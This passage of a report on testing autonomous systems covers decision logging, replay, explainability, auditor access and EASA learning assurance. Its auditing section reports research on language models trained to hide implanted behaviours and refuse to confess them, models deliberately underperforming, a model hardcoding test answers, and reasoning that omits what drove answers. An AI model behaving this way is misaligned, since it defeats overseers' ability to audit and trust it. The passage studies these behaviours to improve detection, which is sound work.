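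A complete log of one crash cannot show how often the same fault occurs harmlessly. Uber's software changed its label for the woman repeatedly before the car hit her, but the NTSB's timeline does not show how often labels changed during the 50,000 earlier runs. An unstable label might be a very good warning of danger if labels rarely changed on those runs, but it would be a poor one by itself if they changed on almost every run. Investigators select cases because someone was hurt, so they would also need the logs of uneventful trips to find out which is true.

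Knowing the outcome can also distort judgement. Hawley says that the general who requested his study wanted to know how the Army had reached a point where the Patriot incidents were "almost inevitable". The incidents may look inevitable only to someone who knows they happened. People who built a system can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a scenario as far-fetched. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the taxi could have tracked the pedestrian through the collision.

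One safeguard against hindsight bias is to ask what evidence existed before the accident. The Patriot tests had already shown misclassification, and Uber's engineers could have foreseen that people sometimes cross roads away from crosswalks. People at Cruise could have considered that someone might be under the car after a collision, though it would be unreasonable to expect them to predict the exact sequence in San Francisco.

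Investigators must also distinguish a fix that would have prevented one accident from a fix that would prevent similar ones. If Cruise had labelled the lane edge correctly on its map, the taxi would probably have stayed where it first stopped. But its software could still have mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact. In an inner lane, that mistake could have led the taxi to pull over with someone underneath it, even with a correct map.

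## Recording and reading a system's internal decisions

Unlike accident investigators, who have only what the machine happened to record, testers can choose in advance what it records and can rerun the same decision with one part changed. If the software has separate parts that people can recognise, testers can use these records and reruns to find which part caused a failure.

### Telling one kind of error from another

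Suppose the delivery vehicle has driven into the mattress. Sparrow and colleagues would have testers first determine whether perception or reasoning was at fault. Testers need a recording of what the sensors sent to the perception software and how the world model changed in response. They compare that change with the change the designers specified for correct perception of the same readings. If the lidar picked up a clear echo but no object appeared in the world model, perception failed. If "stationary object, probably soft debris" appeared but the vehicle still predicted an empty lane, reasoning failed. If the lidar picked up nothing, the problem may be the sensor, and the software may have performed as well as it could.

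Writing the specification is difficult because what counts as correct perception depends on the mission. A vehicle that only has to avoid the mattress needs the mattress's size and position, but not its colour. The IDA researchers see no value in facts the machine never uses, so testers shouldn't penalise it for lacking them. Timing matters too, because a correct label doesn't help if it arrives too late to brake.

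IDA defines a bad choice as one that conflicts with the mission's goals and priorities even though the machine's understanding of the situation is complete and correct. To identify one, testers compare the conclusions the machine reached in the reasoning stage with those it needed for the selection stage. An error that is harmless at one stage may matter at the next. If the machine perceives the mattress half a metre too far to the right, it can still predict correctly that the mattress will stay where it is, but it may then choose a path that hits it. Testers therefore have to find out which errors disrupt the next stage before they can decide whether a stage is accurate enough.

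IDA also distinguishes an incorrect world model, which contradicts the facts, from an incomplete one, which leaves out something the machine needs. Its example is a vehicle deciding how to brake. Feedback from the wheels about their grip may be enough on most roads, but on ice the vehicle might brake much better if it also had data on the temperature, the recent weather or the road material. The information can also be too coarse. Knowing that it rained in the past week is less useful than knowing that it has been raining for half an hour.

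Comparing the model with ground truth reveals errors but can miss omissions, because every fact in an incomplete model may be true. To find what is missing, testers may have to experiment, for example by supplying the temperature and checking whether the vehicle stops sooner. Sparrow and colleagues want developers to identify missing kinds of information early, because the solution might be a new sensor.

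### Replaying a decision with one stage corrected

Porter and colleagues suggest that testers of modular systems step backwards through the recorded stages, varying parts of the data to find where an error began. They also point out that the connections that record data could be made to inject it. Together these ideas give testers a procedure:

1. Record what each stage receives and what it passes on, along with the contents of memory at the start.
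2. Compare each stage's output with ground truth.
3. Run the software again on the recorded data and check that the failure recurs.
4. Replace perception's output with the correct one, leave the other stages alone and run the software once more. If the failure disappears, perception caused it.
5. If the failure remains, correct the output of reasoning as well. If the failure now disappears, reasoning caused it. If it still remains, the machine chose badly despite a correct understanding.

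In the mattress crash, the log might show that perception labelled the mattress a plastic bag, reasoning predicted that it would blow clear, and selection kept the vehicle at the same speed. The tester changes the label to "mattress" and replays the decision. If the vehicle brakes, the wrong label caused the crash. If the vehicle predicts that a mattress will blow clear too and keeps its speed, a correct label would not have prevented the crash. The tester needs the replay because comparing the log with ground truth would reveal the labelling error but not whether it made a difference.

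The last stage in the chain may be a person. IDA describes a radar operator who keeps missing a certain type of threat. The radar may not detect the threat, perception may misclassify it, reasoning may conclude that no alert is necessary, selection may choose a poor way to alert the operator, or the operator may overlook the alert. A log of every stage shows where the failure occurred.

Some failures have no single source. In an example from IDA, a person and a machine follow different plans, either of which would have worked if both had followed it. In a replay, changing either plan to match the other would prevent the failure, so replay gives no basis for blaming only one of them.

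Replay also becomes less reliable after the corrected decision. If the vehicle now brakes where it originally drove on, the recorded camera images no longer match its position. A simulator has to generate the images from that point on, and any errors in the simulator carry over into the replay.

Injected data can also stand in for enemy equipment that test ranges would like to test against but rarely own. Porter and colleagues suggest relabelling a shipping container as a tank, or a mannequin as a living person, and passing the new label on to the later stages. This tests reasoning and selection but not perception. It also creates a security risk, since an enemy who gained control of the connection used to inject the labels could feed the machine false ones.

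A stage's accuracy depends on how often each kind of case occurs. In an example from Porter and colleagues, a machine moves ahead of troops and declares whether a route is free of mines. Testers try it on 100 routes with mines and 100 without. It correctly warns on 99 of the mined routes and correctly clears 95 of the others, so its accuracy in the test is 97%. But if only one in ten of the routes it checks in service has mines, 69% of its warnings are right, and if only one in a hundred does, 17% are. Testers can still use equal numbers of mined and clear routes, as long as they use the real proportions when calculating the results.

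### Two systems with the same score

A constructed example shows what logs and replay add to a test score. Two versions of the delivery vehicle each face the same 1,000 scenes with something in the road. System A always perceives the object correctly but chooses the wrong response in 4% of scenes. System B perceives the object correctly in 80% of scenes and then always responds well. In the other 20% it falls back on a default action, which is to drive on. Most of the things it fails to recognise on the test route are leaves and litter, so driving on is right in 80% of those scenes. Its score is

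0.80 + (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.96,

the same as A's.

Now suppose both versions are used beside a street market, where the objects B fails to recognise are mostly crates and people. Driving on is right in only 20% of the scenes with an unrecognised object, so B's score falls to 0.80 + (0.20 × 0.20) = 0.84, or 84%, while A still scores 96%.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes perceived correctly, out of 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
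| Right action despite wrong perception | 0 | 160 |
| Failures on the test route | 40 | 40 |
| Failures left after testers correct perception | 40 | 0 |
| Score on the test route | 96% | 96% |
| Score beside the market | 96% | 84% |

Replaying the scenes with correct perception removes all of B's failures and none of A's, so the developers know before either system is released that B needs better perception and A needs better selection. The log is informative even without replay, because it also contains the 160 scenes in which B was wrong about the object but still acted correctly. A tester who reads the logs can expect to find ten of B's perception errors in about 50 scenes. A tester who sees only outcomes needs about 250 scenes to collect ten failures, and has no log to show that their cause differs from that of A's failures.

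Porter and colleagues want testers to diagnose successes as well as failures. An unexpected success may be luck or a clever solution nobody had thought of. In an IDA briefing, *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, Tate (2019) says testers care about the right behaviour for the right reasons because the reasons extrapolate to situations that nobody will test.

Testers could also compare the systems by running both in the market, where 100 scenes should produce about 16 failures from B and four from A. This test is easy and doesn't require examining either system's internal decisions, but testers must first suspect that the market matters. The log gives them a reason to, because it shows that B's score depends on most unrecognised objects being harmless. The log is less helpful for A. The example assumes that A still chooses wrongly in 4% of scenes, and testers would have to check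 whether crowds make its choices worse.

### Building the recorder

At a minimum, testers need the inputs a system received and the action it took. Porter and colleagues argue that the system has to record these itself. People could not write down the conditions at every test point, and their notes would be too coarse. A machine may respond identically to identical data, but two scenes that a person would describe as "mattress, dusk, rain" can differ in thousands of pixels. A tester who tries to reproduce a failure from that description may see the vehicle brake correctly and wrongly conclude that it behaves at random.

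They recommend recording the intermediate stages too. Early in testing, nobody knows which data matter, so the recorder may have to capture everything. Later it can keep a smaller core set, provided engineers can add to it after an update or an accident. The recordings also need protection, because an enemy who could read them might work out how the system makes decisions, and one who could alter them might corrupt its later training or evaluation.

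With such a recorder, a system can also log decisions it isn't permitted to carry out. Porter and colleagues imagine an autonomous fighter aircraft that the military has certified only for reconnaissance. On each flight, it also records which targets it would have attacked electronically, and evaluators use the record to decide whether to allow such attacks under human supervision. This exposes the software to real conditions at little risk. But the logged attacks never affect what happens next, so the record has the same weakness as the open-loop driving tests, in which a bad plan has no consequences.

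The Department of Defense calls this kind of recording cognitive instrumentation. According to its September 2025 guidebook, developers build tools into the system to record its sensor readings, its internal picture of its surroundings and how it reached each decision. Analysts then display the data in a readable form and mark where the system was uncertain. Testers also vary the conditions to see how the record changes.

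The guidebook says these tools should be able to distinguish coding errors from inadequate algorithms, insufficient training data and faulty hardware, but it describes no case in which anyone has used them this way. It notes that "resources are lacking" for the method and refers readers to a 2019 survey of explainable AI, a field that develops ways of making AI decisions understandable. By contrast, it cites a specific tool for runtime assurance, in which a separate monitor takes control when a machine nears a safety limit. Developers who want cognitive instrumentation today must largely design it themselves, and the guidebook warns of significant engineering costs and more data than testers can handle.

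Recording can also affect the system being recorded. The guidebook's advice on runtime assurance notes that observing a running program usually slows it a little. Sparrow and colleagues write that military systems often have little room, weight or power to spare for instruments. If developers fit a recorder for the tests and remove it before service, the machine in service differs slightly from the one that passed. Leaving the recorder in place avoids this and gives investigators a record to read after an accident.

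### Networks without separate stages

An end-to-end system is a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into actions. *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* gives the example of NVIDIA's PilotNet, which turns camera images into steering commands. PilotNet keeps no internal representation of the terrain, so if it steers into a mattress, the tester has no label to compare with ground truth and no prediction to correct and replay.

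The developer can easily save every number inside the network for every image, but it is not obvious what the numbers mean. Porter and colleagues note that it is unclear which layers or nodes matter for the output, or how. They favour hybrid designs, in which several networks pass readable results to one another, because each handover is a natural place to attach a recorder.

Handovers between components can create faults. Uber's software discarded an object's history whenever the object's label changed, which could not happen in a system without labels. But investigators could find this fault only because they could read the labels. A developer who chooses an end-to-end network for its performance therefore loses some ability to explain its failures, and testers will have to rely more on changing the inputs and on separate tools that try to interpret the network.

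### Testing the explanations

One such tool is the heatmap, which led researchers to the tag in the horse photographs. For PilotNet, heatmaps suggest that the network makes almost no use of the road surface and steers by features that indicate where the road isn't. This might seem reasonable, since a road's edges mark where it goes. The heatmaps can't show what the network would do on a wide expanse of asphalt with no edges in view, but they give testers a good reason to find out.

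A heatmap can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the network has learned. To check, researchers can replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and draw the map again. This removes everything the network learned, so if the new map still neatly outlines the horse, the outline comes from the photograph and not from training. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) ran this check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and found that some existing methods failed it. Passing the check shows only that a map depends on the weights, so testers still need to change the picture to confirm what the map suggests.

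Casper and colleagues cite evidence that many explanations treating the system as a black box fail to identify which input features caused a decision, and that a dishonest developer can manipulate such explanations to make a harmful decision look acceptable.

Language models seem easier to read because many of them write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this text includes what led to the answer, researchers add a hint to a question. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor favours an option it didn't choose. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning reflects this.

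According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Anthropic found in 2025 that some reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, often failed to state what had driven their answers. When a hint had influenced the answer, the models acknowledged it as little as 25% of the time for some kinds of hint.

What testers find also depends on which text they read. Reasoning models produce "thinking" text before writing a separate answer for the user. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint in 93% of its thinking texts and in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. The researchers counted these mentions by searching for keywords, so they treat the figures as a guide to the size of the gap. Even so, a tester who logged only the answers would have missed nearly all of the mentions.

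Scores for faithfulness, the match between a system's stated reasoning and the real cause of its decision, depend heavily on the scoring method. In *Lie to Me*, one language model rated 69.7% of cases faithful, while a combination of keyword patterns and another model rated 82.6% faithful. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. A developer could make the same system look better or worse by choosing the method, so a faithfulness score means little unless the method is reported with it.

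*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* questions the test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also argues that searching for particular words can mislead, since a model might name the professor even though her opinion made no difference. The paper's experiments used small models, with three to eight billion parameters, so they may not show how larger ones behave.

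Replaying a decision with one step of the reasoning edited is a more direct test than checking whether the reasoning mentions a factor. If the answer changes, it depended on that step. Otherwise, the step may have had no effect. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites work from 2026 that examined models' internal activity and found that some settled on an answer early, then kept writing reasoning that served no purpose. If a driving system reports that it slowed down for a cyclist, testers should treat this as a hypothesis and run the scene again without the cyclist.

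### How much access auditors need

Most of these methods require the developer to let testers in. Casper and colleagues classify access as follows:

| Access | What the auditor can use | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets and hand-made attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of different outputs | Searches guided by that information |
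| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the system, but no copying of its parameters | Almost everything that white-box access allows |
| White-box | The whole system | Precise attacks, study of the internal workings and further training |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and the developer's own test results | Review of the development process and better-aimed tests |

White-box access makes some searches much more efficient. An auditor who can see how a vision network calculates its output can work out which small change to each pixel would do most to cause an error. A black-box auditor has to estimate this from many separate trials. An auditor who can train the model further can also uncover harmful abilities that the developer has suppressed but not removed.

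Casper and colleagues argue that internal evidence can also support claims about what a system won't do. Suppose an auditor worries that a language model panders to its users' politics. Fair answers to some users are weak evidence of how the model will answer the next one. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could predict from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, though a weak classifier might miss information that the model uses. The researchers accept that such methods are imperfect.

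Manufacturers often refuse access to their systems because they want to protect trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses through a restricted interface or work at the developer's site under confidentiality agreements. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 experts to inspect nuclear facilities in person. Such arrangements could help the government testers who found that proprietary software had made an otherwise readable system a black box.

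Casper and colleagues base their argument on a survey of techniques. Experiments in which auditors try to find hidden faults provide more mixed evidence. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it, comparing teams with and without access to its weights and training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the objective. With only four teams, it is hard to separate the effect of access from differences in skill. *AuditBench* also reports an experiment by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

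AuditBench replaces the human teams with a software agent so that researchers can repeat the investigation many times. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or inventing citations, and trained the models not to admit it. The agent could chat with a model and use one other tool, and then had ten guesses at the behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

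With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box:

- Text completion, in which the model continues a piece of raw text outside the usual chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%.
- Having the model write the user's next message raised it to 53.2%.
- Forcing the model to begin its reply with chosen words raised it to 51.6%.

These tools worked only when another language model supplied them with varied prompts. When the agent wrote its own prompts, it did no better than with chat alone. The researchers call the tools black-box because the tools do not read or change the model's internals, but an auditor with only an ordinary chat window could not use them.

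White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. One tool, which altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced the success rate across all the models to 22.3%. It often caused models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on those faults.

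Some white-box tools produced useful evidence that the investigating agent failed to use. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing the answers to the test cases into its code. A tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. Their agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and they expect the gap may narrow as agents improve.

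These results seriously challenge the view that auditors always do better with more access. They are less relevant to IDA's argument, because the agent had to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas replay starts from a failure that testers have already seen. Black-box tools could be better at finding a problem and still be unable to show which stage of a vehicle's software caused it.

How researchers build their test models may also affect which tools seem to work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined two other collections of models with implanted behaviours and found that some had lost general abilities during training. One group had learned to use a hidden rule to answer yes or no to a question about buying a car, and could no longer give any reason for the answer.

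When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method, much of the lost ability returned. The logit lens, a tool that translates a network's intermediate calculations into words, improved more on models whose general abilities improved more. In the second collection, of 19 models, the tool also worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge. These are correlations, so something else about the training could explain them.

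The logit lens was one of the tools that gave the agent little help in AuditBench. Wang and colleagues did not re-examine those models, and Sheshadri and colleagues had checked that they could still follow instructions, so damage to the models may not explain the poor result. Artificial training can also make white-box tools look more effective than they are. Training a model on documents that describe a behaviour can leave obvious traces of that behaviour in the model's internal activity, which a white-box tool can easily detect. A model that acquired the same fault through ordinary training might show no such traces.

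## Evidence from the algorithms and training data

Even when nobody can interpret the numbers inside a network, testers can examine how its developers produced them. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says that a machine-learning model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and the learning process behind it. The development record includes the training data, labelling instructions, training settings and results of earlier versions. Testers can use it to identify possible weaknesses that they have not yet tested for.

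### What the record adds to a test

Suppose the delivery vehicle passes every trial with debris in the road, but all 4,000 pictures of debris in its training data were taken on dry days. The tester then has a reason to doubt its performance in rain before running any wet trials. The vehicle's score on held-back pictures would not reveal this gap, because those pictures come from the same dry days. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, warn that test-set accuracy can inspire too much confidence because relying on it assumes that most future data will resemble past data.

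The record also shows how people made the labels. When an object is rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can make many of its labels wrong. Suppose one scene in 1,000 contains a mattress, and annotators mislabel one in 1,000 of the scenes with a mattress and one in 1,000 of the scenes without. In a million scenes, they correctly label 999 of the 1,000 mattresses but also mark 999 empty scenes as containing one, so half of the "mattress" labels are wrong. A perfect detector scored against those labels would appear to miss half the mattresses.

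A log of discarded designs helps the tester interpret the score of the one that was kept. Suppose a team trains 20 networks that are each right 90% of the time, tests them all on 500 pictures and keeps the best. If the networks make their errors independently, luck will raise the winner's score to about 92.5%. The increase is smaller if they tend to fail on the same pictures. EASA warns in its 2024 guidance that correcting a model after testing it may invalidate the test set and require a new one.

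Discarded designs can also reveal a trade-off. If the team dropped a version that detected more mattresses but braked needlessly, the remaining misses probably result from the choice to avoid needless braking, and searching for a coding error would waste time.

### Bad algorithm or bad training data

When a trained system misses too many targets or raises too many false alarms, Sparrow and colleagues at IDA want testers to find out whether the algorithm or the training data is to blame. In their simplest example, every cat in the training pictures is a house cat or a tiger, so the system will probably be poor at recognising cougars. The design may be sound and the code free of bugs, so the remedy is more pictures. A system also cannot give an answer that the labels never included. If the delivery vehicle's labels cover only vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and litter, it cannot identify a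 mattress.

Comparing error rates at different points helps to locate the fault:

- Many errors on the training data itself suggest that the algorithm is too simple for the task or that the labels contradict one another.
- Few errors on the training data but many on held-back data from the same collection suggest overfitting, in which the system learns peculiarities of its examples.
- Few errors on both but many in service suggest that the collection does not resemble the conditions of use.

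These are only indications. IDA expects that developers may have to experiment with different algorithms and different ways of sampling the data. They could keep the data fixed and change the algorithm, then do the reverse. They would also need to train each version several times to separate the effect of the change from that of the random seed.

Sometimes neither more data nor a better algorithm will help. Ellis and colleagues distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as developers collect more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the world and does not shrink. If a camera records wet asphalt and grey fabric as the same pixels, more pictures from that camera will not help tell them apart, so the developers need a different sensor.

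### When one scene in a thousand contains a target

Suppose a detector raises an alarm in 99% of scenes that contain a target and 1% of scenes that don't. On a test set where half the scenes contain a target, 99% of its alarms are correct. In service, where one scene in 1,000 contains a target, about 91% of its alarms are false.

| | Balanced test | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a target | 1,000 | 1,000 |
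| Scenes without a target | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Correct alarms | 990 | 990 |
| False alarms | 10 | 9,990 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 99% | 9% |

If s is the share of targets detected, f the false-alarm rate and r the share of scenes with a target, the share of alarms that are real is

s × r ÷ [s × r + f × (1 − r)].

For nine alarms in ten to be real, the false-alarm rate f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.011%. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 27,000 target-free scenes without a false alarm to show this, but the balanced test has only 1,000.

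The training data affects the detector's stated confidence in the same way. Suppose the detector reports 99% confidence that a scene contains a target, and that figure is accurate when half the scenes contain one. The odds of a target are then 99 to 1. If empty scenes are 999 times as common as scenes with targets in service, the odds fall to 99 to 999, a probability of about 9%. Developers can correct for this if they know how often targets occur. A tester who reads "99%" in a log needs the development record to find out whether they made this correction.

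According to Sparrow and colleagues, developers commonly train detectors of rare events on balanced data and compensate by penalising false alarms more heavily than misses. This makes alarms more trustworthy but biases the detector against raising them. Ellis and colleagues note that for a commercial self-driving car, a needless stop probably does less harm than hitting a pedestrian, so it seems that misses should be penalised more heavily.

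The two views are compatible once frequency is taken into account. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, and empty scenes are 999 times as common as targets. On balanced training data, the penalty for a false alarm should then be 999 ÷ 100, or about ten times the penalty for a miss. If the tester finds that the developers made it 100 times instead, they have in effect treated a miss as only ten times as bad as a needless stop. The developers may have trouble defending that choice, and a test run would show only that the vehicle misses faint targets.

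### Copies of the same rare cases

Developers often have too few examples of a rare event to balance the data, so they oversample, or use the same examples many times. Sparrow and colleagues warn that this increases the risk of overfitting and weakens cross-validation, the usual way of detecting it. In cross-validation, developers divide the data into parts, train on all but one, test on the remaining part, and repeat until every part has been used for testing.

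Suppose the delivery vehicle's developers have 20 photographs of mattresses on roads. They copy each one 50 times, shuffle the 1,000 copies and divide them into five parts, then train the network on four parts and test it on the fifth. Each part will contain about ten copies of every photograph, so the network will already have trained on every photograph in the test. A network that had memorised the 20 photographs would get a perfect score, but it might not recognise any other mattress.

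Duplicates can be kept out of the test set by dividing the 20 original photographs into training and test sets first, then copying only the training photographs. But 20 photographs are still too few. Even if they were a fair sample of mattresses, recognising all 20 would only support the claim that the vehicle misses no more than about 14% of mattresses. A tester who mistook the 1,000 copies for separate photographs would put that limit at 0.3%.

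For safety-related applications, EASA requires a test set that shares no data point with the data used in training. Two video frames recorded a thirtieth of a second apart are different data points, but they are nearly identical because they show the same scene from almost the same place. Developers can avoid splitting such near-copies between the training and test sets by keeping all the frames from one drive in the same set. Testers can check that they did so only if the record links each frame to its drive.

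### The York process

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a process at the University of York for gathering such evidence during development. AMLAS covers components that learn from labelled examples before release and do not continue learning afterwards. It also provides standard patterns for arguing from the evidence that a component is acceptably safe within a particular system. The process has six stages:

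1. Scoping. Engineers describe the component's role and surroundings, and identify the safety requirements that the wider system places on it.
2. Safety requirements. They turn these into measurable targets for the model, such as detecting 99% of mattresses at 40 metres, and record why the targets are adequate.
3. Data management. They specify what data would be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, record how they collected it, and check the result against the specification.
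4. Model learning. They log their design choices and the results of their own tests.
5. Verification. They test the finished model on data that played no part in its development.
6. Deployment. They test the component inside the whole system and record how the system copes with its errors.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a component of a pedestrian emergency braking system and reports that the full process produces 34 items of evidence.

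According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the safety requirements in AMLAS always concern performance and robustness, meaning how often the model is right and how well it withstands changes in its input. A model that relied on a shortcut could therefore meet every requirement, unless a robustness test happened to alter the cue it used.

### Learning assurance in aviation

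"Learning assurance" is EASA's term for the planned actions that justify confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in a learning process, and that the resulting model will work on new data. Conventional aviation software follows a V-shaped plan, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA extends the V into a W by adding steps for data and learning. In its March 2024 guidance, EASA asks for the following evidence, among other things.

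| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Requirements | The range of conditions the component must handle, such as brightness and blur, and quality standards for the data |
| Data | Origins, labelling rules, checks on coverage, and separate sets for training, validation and testing |
| Learning plan | The network's design, the penalty function, the starting values, acceptable error levels, and a limit on how much worse the model could do on new data |
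| Training | Training curves, validation results, the effect of any later compression, and evidence that the process is repeatable |
| Verification | Test results, sensitivity to changes in the training data, and performance with noise, bad weather and misleading inputs |
| Implementation | Test results for the version that will run in service |

To check coverage, developers can divide each condition into ranges and count the examples in every combination. Twenty conditions with five ranges each give 95 trillion combinations, so ten million pictures would leave almost all of them empty. Taking the conditions two at a time gives only 4,750 combinations, with an average of 400,000 pictures in each, so an empty one, such as debris on a wet road, would be easy to notice. EASA accepts that such checks need expert judgement in most cases, and that nobody can list every possible background in an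 image.

The limit on how much worse a model could do on new data is harder to supply. One formula in EASA's guidance puts the gap between the error rates in training and in service below

√{[d × ln(2n ÷ d) + ln(1 ÷ δ)] ÷ n},

where n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, and d measures the flexibility of the type of model. More precisely, d is the largest number of examples that such models could label in every possible way. If d is a million and n is ten million, the limit is about 55 percentage points, which is useless. Bringing it down to one point would take about 124 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that for large networks these limits are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of training data.

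Developers can get a much tighter limit from fresh test data. About 15,000 independent test examples are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate in service is no more than one percentage point above the test rate, by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. But this is ordinary black-box evidence, and it holds only if the test examples are a fair sample of the conditions in service.

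EASA's guidance is still changing. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

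The 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work under their full oversight. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of the guidance that extends it to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, including operations with no human user present. Only this draft covers the autonomous systems that are hardest to test, and comments on it closed in August.

Systems that keep learning in service pose another problem because their training record is never complete. The 2024 guidance rules out such systems for now. Sparrow and colleagues suggest a compromise for military systems, which would keep learning but act on what they learn only after people have examined it.

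### Whether a sound process shows a sound product

The US National Research Council argued in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) that a good development process does not prove that the resulting software is dependable. Engineers can follow every step and still produce a faulty program. The council accepted that process evidence has uses, such as showing that the software in service is the version that engineers tested.

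Machine learning strengthens the criticism. D'Amour and colleagues compared 50 copies of an image classifier whose development records differed only in the random seed, and found that some handled pixelated images better than others. A simple test could identify the best copy, but no audit of the data or the design could have done so.

Defenders of process evidence can reply that it shows what tests have missed. In that experiment, pixelation lowered every copy's accuracy by far more than the copies differed from one another. A tester who knew that the training pictures were ordinary photographs would have had good reason to try degraded ones. EASA also asks developers to look for errors that come from collecting data from a single source. That search might have led someone to the source tag in the horse photographs.

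A gap in the training data is a reason to test the system, not proof that it will fail. One of the CoinRun agents, for example, learned to find coins in parts of the level where it had never seen any. Good coverage is also weak evidence of success, because a network may learn a shortcut even from varied data. The record of the training data is therefore most useful for choosing tests and for challenging claims that go beyond what was tested.

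EASA limits how far it will rely on learning assurance. For now, it will not accept machine learning in aircraft system components at the two highest levels of criticality, where failures have the worst consequences. It says that some of the methods for meeting its strictest objectives do not yet exist, and that there is limited operational experience with the guidance.

### Checking audits against later failures

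Official bodies continued to stress evidence about data in 2025 and 2026. The Department of Defense lists the realism, availability and adequacy of data among the main problems in testing autonomous systems. EASA suggests that regulators ask how developers selected, labelled and protected their datasets, and whether the data is representative. These recommendations are based on how machine learning works and do not measure how often an audit correctly predicts a failure in use.

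To measure this, auditors would have to record their predictions before a system enters service. Suppose they flag conditions that make up 5% of a vehicle's miles as poorly covered by the training data. If 40% of its later failures occur in those conditions, its failure rate there is about 13 times the rate elsewhere, and the audit was informative. If 5% of the failures occur there, the auditors could have done as well by choosing miles at random.

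The comparison would be fair only if the vehicle still drove in the flagged conditions with the same software. A sensible developer would collect the missing data or keep the vehicle out of those conditions, so there could be no failures to count even if the audit was right. Researchers could avoid this problem by running the original version in simulation, or by having it record what it would have done while a person drives.

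## Experiments on people working with autonomous systems

Many autonomous systems share their decisions with a person, so algorithms and training data account for only part of the work. Suppose each delivery vehicle calls a remote supervisor three times an hour, for two minutes each time. If she looks after one vehicle, she is always free to answer. If she looks after five, the other four take up 24 minutes of every hour, so about two calls in five arrive while she is busy. With ten, calls fill the whole hour and a queue builds up. The software is the same in each case, but its safety depends on what the vehicle does while it waits for her.

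Sparrow and colleagues treat the concept of operations as part of the design under test. Military programmes have traditionally finished a design and then trained people to use it. But an autonomous system's design already limits what the person can do, and training cannot make up for a role that people are bad at. Watching for parked fire engines while supervising Tesla's Autopilot may have been such a role.

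Some failures can't be attributed to the person or the machine alone. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes an imaginary air traffic control system that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. One of the failures it lists is a recommendation that keeps changing. Even if each version is the best available at that moment and the controller reads at a normal speed, she might never finish one version before the next replaces it.

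### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust means relying on a machine as much as its reliability warrants. Too much trust leads people to accept the machine's mistakes, and too little leads them to ignore its good advice. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, point out that vendors benefit from maximising trust, whereas testers should want it to be accurate. They also count more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems, so two trust scores may not be comparable.

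Questionnaires record how people feel about a machine. To find out how much they rely on it, testers can compare how often people accept its suggestions with how often the suggestions are right. Testers also need to count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, because the acceptance rate can match the machine's reliability even when people accept the wrong suggestions. Suppose a machine makes 18 suggestions, of which 12 are right. Someone who accepts 12 at random will, on average, accept only eight of the right suggestions and reject only two of the wrong ones. That makes ten correct decisions, while accepting every suggestion would make 12.

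### The RoboLeader experiments

RoboLeader is a software agent that plans routes for a team of robots on behalf of a human supervisor. In an early experiment, it shortened missions but did not help people spot more targets, even though it did some of their work. The US Army Research Laboratory later tested whether people would catch more of its mistakes if it explained its plans.

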